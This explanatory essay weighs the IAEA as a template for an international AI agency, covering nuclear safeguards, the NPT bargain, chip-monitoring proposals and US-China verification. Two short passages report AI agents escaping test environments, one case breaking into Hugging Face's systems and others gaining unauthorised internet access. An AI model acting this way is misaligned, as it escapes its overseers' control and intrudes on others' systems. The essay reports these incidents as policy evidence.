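# The IAEA as an institutional template for AI governance

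## What the IAEA is and why it is proposed as a model for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. It has 182 member states. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. Governments approved its founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957. The agency belongs to the UN system but runs its own affairs, and reports to both the General Assembly and the Security Council.

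Politicians, company heads and researchers have proposed an "IAEA for AI", an international body that would oversee advanced artificial intelligence, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Some of the functions people associate with the phrase are not the IAEA's. A separate treaty makes the rule, and the UN Security Council decides what happens to a state that breaks it.

### Who does what in the nuclear regime

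Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the IAEA uses to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the US, Russia, the UK, France and China) and does not require them to accept safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

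Each state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material. The state declares what it holds and where, and IAEA inspectors verify the declaration. If the declaration proves inaccurate, the agency's governing board can formally find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, which are the nuclear-weapon states, can veto them.

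The Board of Governors ("the Board"), made up of 35 states, makes most of the agency's decisions. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, meets once a year to approve the budget and the choice of Director General. The Director General leads the Secretariat, which is the agency's staff, including its inspectors. Rafael Grossi of Argentina has held the post since December 2019.

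The IAEA is thirteen years older than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the treaty it is best known for verifying. Under its Statute, the agency had to ensure, so far as it could, that the help it gave to states did not serve a military purpose, and it could apply safeguards to a state's other nuclear activities if that state asked. The NPT then made accepting safeguards an obligation for most of the world. A proposal that copies only the IAEA therefore leaves out the treaty obligations that its inspectors verify.

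### Why the same material serves reactors and bombs

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers want around 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to the level used in bombs.

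Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. If a plant loses none of the seven, it has to remove about 844 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4.5% uranium-235, and only about 148 more to reach 90%. Real plants do lose some uranium-235, but a state with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has still done roughly three quarters of the separation work for a bomb. The regime classifies uranium enriched above 20% as highly enriched.

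The other route is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature but builds up in any reactor that burns uranium, because some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. Since plutonium is a different element from uranium, a chemical plant can separate it from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. The plutonium can then be used in new reactor fuel or in weapons.

A state cannot give up these materials without giving up most of nuclear power, so the regime permits them and counts them. Counting works because the materials are scarce, hard to make and easy to detect. This is central to the case against the comparison made by Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, and Patricia Lewis, a former research director at the London policy institute Chatham House. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), they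 write that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without these materials and that inspectors can find the tiniest traces of them. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. The main technical dispute about an AI agency is how closely compute resembles nuclear materials.

### What people have meant by an "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA does several jobs that a proposal for an AI agency can copy separately. It inspects nuclear facilities under its safeguards system, publishes safety standards for reactors and radiation, and gives member states training, equipment and expert help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. An AI agency would need very different things from governments depending on which job it copied. An inspectorate would need a right of entry, a standards body could get by with experts and an agreed text, and a benefit-sharing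 body would need something that its members want and cannot easily get elsewhere.

Academic writers discussed the IAEA as a model for AI before 2023, but OpenAI's founders made the comparison famous. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), on AI systems far more capable than humans. They proposed an international authority over any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit deployment and set security requirements. They thought tracking compute and energy use would make the scheme workable. Companies would begin by voluntarily adopting parts of it, and individual countries would follow. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave each country to decide what an AI may say, and models below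 the threshold would need no licence or audit. The post gives no figure for the threshold and names no treaty that would oblige states to admit inspectors.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea within weeks but changed what the agency would do. *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, a UN transcript from 12 June 2023, records him telling a reporter that he was favourable to an agency inspired by the IAEA, which he called a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create such a body. Five weeks later, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN entity and offered three models: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for air travel; and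 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research but does not regulate. The entity would help countries benefit from AI, reduce the risks, and run any monitoring they agreed on. It would also lend expertise to governments that lack it. Much of this is benefit-sharing, and inspection appears only as something that states might later agree to.

By 2026 Altman himself was using the comparison more loosely. At the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February, he said that AI urgently needed regulation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* quotes him as expecting that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", able to respond quickly as circumstances change. Coordination requires much less authority than auditing a laboratory and holding back a product. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*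 (2026) reports that in the same speech he warned that concentrating the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin.

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that the company would support a global governance body led by the US with China as a member (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) lists the body's tasks as safety benchmarks for advanced models, exchange of information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordination of policy on high-risk deployments. These are the tasks of a standards body that also serves as a channel between rivals, and they do not include inspections. Two months later, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state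 and federal action* (2026) presented American state and federal rules as the groundwork for a US-led global framework.

Altman added an incentive in a *Financial Times* article on 1 July. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make "the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He cited aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as precedents. This version of the proposal comes closest to the original bargain of Atoms for Peace, in which states got help with nuclear technology and accepted conditions on its use.

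Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (РИА Новости, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He thought it almost impossible to cover what is happening in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to govern it all. He would rather work with the leading companies towards certain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. He gave no supporting analysis in the interview, but few people know better what it takes to get inspectors into a country.

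Calls for some kind of international body for AI multiplied in the autumn of 2026. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the agency that verifies the ban on chemical weapons, cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as evidence that governments can manage global risks. A candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general wanted AI regulated much as nuclear weapons are, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Company heads leaned towards standards. *Look to the Skies*, a Regroup Playbook essay in favour of the aviation model over the nuclear one, notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic backed a "global standards body" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged Washington to lead on shared international standards.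 It also describes a declaration, led by Finland and Norway and backed by more than 30 countries, that asked governments to explore whether AI needs a new institution.

OpenAI's plan casts the United States as leader, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the General Assembly in September, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI. Guterres nevertheless went on to ask states, at a summit in Barbados, to agree by the following year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Austria has offered to host in Vienna a UN body that would draw up common rules, as the Russian news site Life.ru reported in *Канцлер Австрии призвал установить международный контроль над ИИ*. None of these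 proposals is a draft treaty. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December 2026, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

### What researchers make of the comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web and found 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history or institutions to advise on AI. They fall into four areas: the early years of nuclear technology and the first attempts to control it, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

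Research on institutions for AI governance often discusses the IAEA, mostly with reservations. Many researchers conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake, and several would combine parts of the IAEA with parts of ICAO, the IPCC or the European physics laboratory CERN. Their main concern is verification. One proposal is to monitor chips rather than software, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Even its advocates acknowledge that chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them. The nuclear field has no real equivalent to this copying.

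Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ. The comparison supplies a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence. It makes it possible to discuss radical ideas, because governments once seriously debated handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international monopoly. It also provides warnings, the best of which concerns the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for such a monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not consider a scheme fair if it locks in one country's lead. A US-led AI body with China as a member would invite the same suspicion.

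Hatz's review included only works that engage with a nuclear case in order to learn from it, so a favourable verdict on the comparison was likely from the start. Counting the uses of an analogy also doesn't test whether the advice drawn from it is good.

Afina and Lewis, who are not part of that group, are much blunter. They think IAEA-style verification would not work for AI, because AI is general-purpose software and open-source release makes it even harder to contain. For products, they prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged release, audits and risk assessments. If there is to be an international agency, they would model it on the IPCC or build on the International Telecommunication Union, which revises its regulations at regular conferences. They do concede that training can require tremendously powerful supercomputers, and advocates of counting chips base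 their case on this point.

Another part of their case has weakened since June 2023, when they wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI. In September 2026 the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Aguirre and Biometric Update both report the panel's warning. The escape from a test does not prove that AI threatens humanity, but it is a kind of evidence that nobody had in 2023.

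Four objections recur in nearly all of this writing. First, AI is intangible, and its tools cross borders with very little trace, as Guterres told the Security Council in the speech in which he welcomed the idea of a new agency. Second, private firms build AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Third, states disagree about how serious the risk is, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has settled the question. Fourth, the IAEA has failed at its own task, above all in Iraq, where its inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, and in North Korea, which went on to build nuclear weapons.

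## What states get in return for accepting inspection

IAEA inspectors can work in a country only because its government agreed to admit them. Some governments agreed because they wanted reactors. Others wanted to know that a neighbour had accepted the same checks, or gave way to an ally they relied on for defence. An AI agency would have to give governments similarly strong reasons to agree, and those that most need persuading already lead in AI.

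### From Atoms for Peace to the NPT

When Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, the American policy of keeping nuclear technology secret had already failed. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Eisenhower proposed that governments holding uranium and fissile material contribute part of their stocks to an international agency, which would guard the material and distribute it for farming, medicine and electric power. One attraction, he told the General Assembly, was that states could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that any attempt at worldwide inspection would bring. The Baruch Plan had required governments to agree on control first, whereas Atoms for Peace would share the technology and attach controls to what was shared.

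The IAEA's bank of nuclear material remained small because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply friendly governments directly. The United States signed agreements with dozens of countries that gave it inspection rights, and later had the IAEA take over much of the inspecting. The agency therefore spent its early years inspecting under agreements that others had negotiated. An AI agency would probably start in the same position, because companies and their home governments would hold the chips and the models.

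Under the Statute, safeguards covered a reactor that a government had obtained through the agency, along with its fuel and any plutonium the fuel produced. They applied to reactors the government had built itself only if it asked. The first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

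Article III of the NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their nuclear material, wherever it came from. In return, Article IV recognises each member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the others to help it get equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article III also forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply, which makes staying out of the treaty less attractive. Because nearly every other government has accepted the same checks, a state can forgo nuclear weapons with less fear of its neighbours. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

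Governments without nuclear weapons have long complained that nuclear-armed states have not kept the disarmament half of this bargain, and they had more reason to in 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired in February without a successor, and the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records.

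### Three kinds of safeguards agreement

The older, narrower agreements survive alongside the comprehensive ones, and the nuclear-weapon states have a kind of their own.

| Agreement | Who has it | What inspectors may check | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | India, Israel, Pakistan | Only the facilities, material or equipment that the agreement names | Foreign supply of, or for, those items |
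| Comprehensive | More than 180 states without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Access to civil nuclear trade, and the knowledge that neighbours accept the same checks |
| Voluntary offer | US, Russia, UK, France, China | Facilities that the IAEA selects from a list drawn up by the state | Mainly an answer to complaints of unequal treatment |

India shows how much a state can get for an item-specific agreement. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, exempted India from its rule that buyers must have comprehensive safeguards. India had agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, while keeping the other eight and its weapons programme outside.

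The nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers of inspection began as a concession to commercial rivals. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others objected that inspection would burden their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while American and British competitors would be exempt. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to the IAEA, and by 1989 all five nuclear-weapon states had agreements in force. Each government lists the facilities open to inspection, leaving out any it considers relevant to national security, and can later remove others. The IAEA inspects only a few of the listed facilities because its budget is tight and it has little reason to spend it on them.

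None of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons is under comprehensive safeguards, so the IAEA inspects a Swiss power reactor more closely than a Russian plutonium plant. Five of the nine have voluntary offer agreements and three have item-specific agreements. North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

The inspection requirements are lopsided because safeguards verify a promise not to make weapons, and the nuclear-weapon states never made that promise. Checking the civilian fuel of a country with a separate military stockpile would reveal almost nothing about its bombs. This is a problem for an AI agency modeled on the IAEA, because the IAEA has very little experience inspecting powerful states that have something to hide.

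### Whether the bargain kept the number of nuclear powers down

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25. He was answering a question about a nuclear test ban and warning of what might happen "unless we are successful". The gap between his figure and today's nine therefore reflects everything governments did afterwards, although admirers of the regime credit it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors.

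A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, lists why particular countries did not get or keep nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes under intense pressure from the US, which offered protection and access to its market and threatened to withdraw military support. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria. Libya gave up its programme after long pressure from the US and Britain. Cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended.

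The essayists say outside pressure or force stopped five of these ten countries, and decisions at home stopped the other five. They don't credit inspectors with stopping any of them. They add that India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand pressure, and got it.

The list is a useful corrective, but it understates the treaty's effect because it covers only abandoned programmes. It leaves out any government that never started one, partly because its neighbours had accepted inspection. The list also overstates the effect of force. Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor did not end Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons, since the secret programme that IAEA inspectors missed came afterwards.

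Export controls also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. Such controls matter most for countries that cannot make the equipment themselves, and they delay a determined buyer more often than they stop one. Pakistan, for example, built its enrichment plant with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands and parts that its agents bought from European firms. Alliances probably did more to restrain rich industrial countries such as Japan and West Germany, which could have built a bomb without much foreign help. Nobody can calculate how much each factor contributed, because pressure, treaty duties and supply restrictions usually affected the same government at once.

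Belfield disputes the claim by some critics of the AI comparison that the IAEA has failed. He replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for breaches, and that 92% of UN members belong to it. Membership is weak evidence, since Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s. A better argument for the agency is that no country has tested a nuclear weapon while inspectors were working there under a comprehensive agreement. But governments set on having the bomb stayed out of the system or left it, so this would also be true if safeguards constrained only governments willing to comply. The agency seems to have done well at letting governments that had other reasons to forgo nuclear weapons prove that they had done so, which is valuable but less than many people expect from an "IAEA for AI".

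### What an AI agency could offer

Chips are the closest thing to the reactors and fuel of the 1950s. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set standards and monitor compliance, backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement". States could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. Exporters would start by giving each chip an identity and entering it in a registry, then add custody records and random audits, and later build monitoring features into the hardware.

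The concentrated supply chain for AI chips favours his scheme. He writes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. If growth continues, he expects the largest training runs to need about 5 gigawatts of electricity and tens of millions of chips (counted in units of Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022) by 2030. He concedes that his scheme becomes much less compelling if the growth stops, if developers find much more efficient algorithms, or if they learn to spread training over many sites.

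A government that wants large data centres but cannot make the chips would have good reason to accept inspection in return for them. The incentive would last, because chips go out of date and have to be replaced. It would do little to persuade a state with its own chip industry or another supplier. After a 1978 American law made comprehensive safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur power station, and France took over. Chinese chipmakers could likewise supply a state that refused to admit AI inspectors. The arrangement would also require the United States to make its chip exports depend on an international body's judgment, and in the 1950s it preferred to choose its nuclear customers itself.

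Access to advanced models, the incentive in Altman's July 2026 proposal, has other weaknesses. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer in seconds. This gives the company strong leverage, but it also gives the customer a reason not to build a health service or an army around the model. A government also will not accept inspectors in exchange for something it can nearly match by downloading a free open model.

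Security assurances would be the hardest benefit to supply. Many governments accepted the NPT because the United States had promised to defend them, and no international agency can make such a promise. Written assurances have also been broken. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later. For AI, the states with the best models might promise not to use AI-run cyberattacks against members, or to help members defend against them. Other governments would have to believe that those states would keep the promise.

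AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rests its case on AI being a general-purpose technology, as Afina and Lewis do. Because AI has so many uses, losing access to chips would hurt a country far more than losing a reactor contract, which makes the threat stronger. But inspection would also be harder for states to accept, since inspectors who count chips would be entering buildings that also serve banks, hospitals and ministries.

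### Inspecting the United States and China

In the nuclear bargain, countries that had the technology offered to share it with countries that wanted it. Most proposals for AI governance, by contrast, address dangers from those who already lead in the technology. Belfield thinks international oversight could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, which are mostly American or Chinese. If an AI agency copied the exemption for nuclear-weapon states, it would have almost nothing to inspect.

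Neither the United States nor China needs what the agency could offer. The United States already has the chips and the models. China wants better access to American chips, but advisers in Washington want to keep that out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and confining the dialogue to technical good practice. That would make agreement easier, but it would also remove the items that might persuade China to accept inspection.

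The United States and China also have reasons to refuse inspection. On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes the AI race to the technology's potential to amplify a state's power. A state that believes this will hesitate to let a rival's nationals into its data centres. China holds that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers and regards many American controls as attempts to preserve dominance, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

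The United States and China could each let the other see what it is doing. Bessent's objection assumes that China would not hold back, or at least that Washington could not rely on it to, and inspection is a way to check. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made the same bargain in the treaties that let them inspect each other's missile bases, and they needed no third party to provide benefits. Those treaties are a closer precedent for a US-Chinese agreement than anything the IAEA does, though the expiry of New START shows that such arrangements can lapse when relations worsen. The Chemical Weapons Convention is another model. It exempts no class of states, and the United States and Russia both destroyed their declared stockpiles under international inspection.

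In September 2026, *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings) set out proposals from two members of a long-running US-Chinese expert dialogue, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and on AI attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two sides could not use the same words for different practices. The proposals resemble the crisis agreements of the Cold War and involve no agency or inspectors, although Reuters presented them as nuclear-style safeguards. Neither government has endorsed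 them. The hotline might go unanswered in a crisis, since Chinese officials declined to take American calls on an existing line during the balloon incident of February 2023.

The governments have gone about as far as the experts. After the Trump-Xi meeting that month, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, without any means of verification or enforcement. Before the meeting, the American side had suggested that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves", according to unnamed sources cited in The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

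*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from both countries, examines how to turn AI commitments into claims that each side could check, and acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity. A cautious first agreement might copy the voluntary offers that nuclear-weapon states made to the IAEA, with each government listing commercial data centres and leaving out military ones. Inspectors and companies would gain practice, but the agreement would do little to restrain the AI race itself, because either side could train its most dangerous system in a building it had left off the list.

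### Agreement on the risk

Even a well-designed offer may fail if governments do not believe in the danger. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that their advanced models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The *Foreign Affairs* essay grants that this alarmed Washington, but doubts that it will sustain the political pressure needed for lasting oversight, because the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale harm. It too points out that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

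Belfield argues that the main powers already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing the models will produce the evidence to settle how serious the threat is. He also argues that standards can start with willing states and spread, as IAEA safeguards did. The agency's history supports his claim that safeguards spread. Its first rules, in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal power. It added larger reactors in 1964, reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968, and comprehensive safeguards followed in the early 1970s.

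Hiroshima also did less to bring about inspection than the objection implies. The Baruch Plan came ten months after the bombing and failed, and the NPT did not come into force for another 24 years. In the 1960s Washington and Moscow came to share an interest in keeping other countries, above all West Germany, from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union had resisted strong safeguards in the 1950s but began to support them around 1963. The two could agree on inspection because it would apply to other countries.

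That is the weak point in Belfield's analogy. A US-Chinese agreement would have to start with inspection of the two powers themselves, or with a threat that both fear from elsewhere, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons. The first steps he proposes have also proved less secure than he expected. They relied partly on President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required American developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

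## Giving one agency both promotion and control

The IAEA itself provides some of the benefits that states get for accepting its inspections. One department sends a country radiotherapy equipment and reactor experts, and another sends inspectors. Diplomats call this combined duty to promote a technology and guard against its misuse the agency's dual mandate. Critics think the two duties conflict, and anyone drafting the charter of an AI agency has to decide whether to give it both.

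### Articles II and III of the Statute

Article II of the Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the agency to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" worldwide. The same article requires it to keep its own help from being used for military purposes, so control began as a condition on aid.

Article III lists seven powers, four of which concern promotion: supporting research, providing materials and equipment, exchanging scientific information and training scientists. One covers safeguards, one covers safety standards, and the last lets the agency acquire its own facilities. The agency must also consider the special needs of the "under-developed areas of the world".

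Under the same article, the agency may not attach political, economic or military conditions to aid if they are incompatible with the Statute. It can still demand the promise of peaceful use that the Statute requires, and Article XII lets the Board suspend aid to a state that breaks its safeguards obligations. But the agency can't refuse aid to a government merely because other members dislike that government.

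### What the agency promotes, and who pays

The aid programme is called technical cooperation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined it in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). In 2007 the programme spent more than $93 million in 122 countries and territories. About 1,290 projects were under way in mid-2008, lasting three to four years on average, and some 1,600 people a year received fellowships to study abroad.

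Much of this work has nothing to do with reactors. The agency trains doctors and physicists to treat cancer with radiation. It also helps farmers get rid of tsetse flies. Technicians sterilise male flies with radiation and release them, and the females they mate with produce no young. Plant breeders irradiate seeds to cause mutations and keep the useful ones, and hydrologists use isotopes to work out how old groundwater is and where it came from.

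The IAEA gives governments planning a first reactor a guide that covers 19 issues, from nuclear law to waste, and sends review missions to judge whether the country is ready. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has also promoted nuclear power in public. The agency and Belgium hosted a summit of government leaders on nuclear energy in Brussels in 2024, and in 2025 Grossi signed a partnership with the World Bank, which had just dropped its long-standing refusal to finance nuclear power.

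Members pay for safeguards mainly through compulsory dues, but most of the money for technical cooperation comes from voluntary payments into a separate fund. Each government has a target share, from 25% for the United States to under 1% for many of the poorest countries. In 2007 the fund fell $3.5 million short of its $80 million target. Sixty-two members had paid less than their share, and 47 of them had paid nothing.

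Poorer members resent that inspection has assured funding while aid depends on voluntary contributions, because they regard help with peaceful nuclear technology as what the NPT bargain promised them. At the General Conference they regularly press for aid funds that are "sufficient, assured and predictable", and they have resisted increases in safeguards funding that come without more money for technical cooperation. How much they gain from the programme is hard to establish. GAO found that the agency had no adequate measure of its impact, such as the number of additional cancer patients treated.

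### The case against combining the roles

The usual objection is that an agency that promotes a technology has a conflict of interest in policing it. The agency gains projects, staff and prestige as more countries use the technology, but a finding that one state has misused its reactors makes voters warier of reactors everywhere. Officials therefore have a motive to give a suspect government the benefit of the doubt, and inspections become lenient without anyone ordering it.

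An agency that promotes nuclear power wants it to spread, but it may not need to be lenient to achieve that. Suppliers won't sell reactors to a country they suspect of wanting a bomb, so the agency also has a reason to inspect well. The objection to combining promotion and control is strongest where strict rules cost the industry money immediately and the accident they prevent may be decades away.

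From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage private companies to build power reactors and also regulate their safety, while making the country's nuclear weapons. In 1972 and 1973 it held long hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a reactor's fuel from melting if a pipe breaks. Some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted the evidence behind the rules it was defending. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to an energy agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

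This split only partly supports the case against the dual mandate, though critics often cite it. President Richard Nixon wanted a separate regulator partly because he hoped it would license reactors faster. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Many of the same people were doing the same work, and they still depended on the companies they regulated for technical information.

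Governments have nevertheless accepted that their own regulators shouldn't also promote the industry. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they negotiated at the IAEA in 1994, requires each member to separate the regulation of nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power. Japan had left its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and moved it out in 2012 after the Fukushima accident. The IAEA thus oversees a rule that it doesn't follow itself. Combining the two roles is easier to defend at the IAEA, because its inspectors can't close a plant or order expensive repairs. They verify where nuclear material is, which costs an operator far less than a demanding safety rule.

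### Technical cooperation with Iran, Syria and others

A promoter's aid could also directly help a state build a bomb. GAO examined the programme's records from 1997 to 2007 for this danger. Over those years Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the US government classed as sponsors of terrorism, received $55.7 million through 111 projects. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, received $24.6 million, most of it for Pakistan. States could also receive aid without signing an Additional Protocol, the voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. In 2007 the agency spent $43.2 million in 62 states and territories that had none in force.

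Three IAEA projects in Iran concerned the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The State Department told Congress that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have refused to transfer such technology to Iran directly. The IAEA therefore gave Iran a way around export controls that the agency's own leading members had drawn up.

Screening of proposed projects was poor. American officials and national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006 for any risk of helping a weapons programme, but for 97% of them they had only the project's title. They flagged 43, of which the IAEA approved 34. The State Department could document its response to the warning in only one case. The IAEA's Safeguards Department did its own reviews, but the agency restricted access to them, so the auditors could not judge their quality. The IAEA also didn't systematically track whether former fellows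 were still doing peaceful work.

These findings concern careless aid and provide little evidence about whether the inspectors became lenient. The auditors did not identify a project that had contributed to a weapon. The State Department maintained that none had been shown to do so, but GAO replied that there was too little information to be confident of that. "Sponsor of terrorism" is also an American category with no standing at the IAEA, and the United States, a permanent member of the Board, had not tried to exclude these countries systematically. In testimony two years later, GAO was still asking for its recommendations to be carried out.

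Iran's case is more damaging. The Board found in September 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but the agency did not broadly restrict aid to Iran until 17 months later, in February 2007. In the meantime, it refused one request, for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons. The wider cuts came only after a Security Council resolution in December 2006 limited the aid to purposes such as food, medicine and safety. In March 2007 the Board approved the full or partial suspension of 22 of Iran's 55 projects.

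Agency officials told GAO that the Secretariat had no power to withhold aid, even from a state that the Board had found in breach. The programme's head said that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" taking part, and that any exclusion was for the Board to consider. The Board had that power under Article XII but chose not to use it until the Security Council acted. Disagreement among governments about Iran therefore explains the delay at least as much as officials' efforts to protect a programme.

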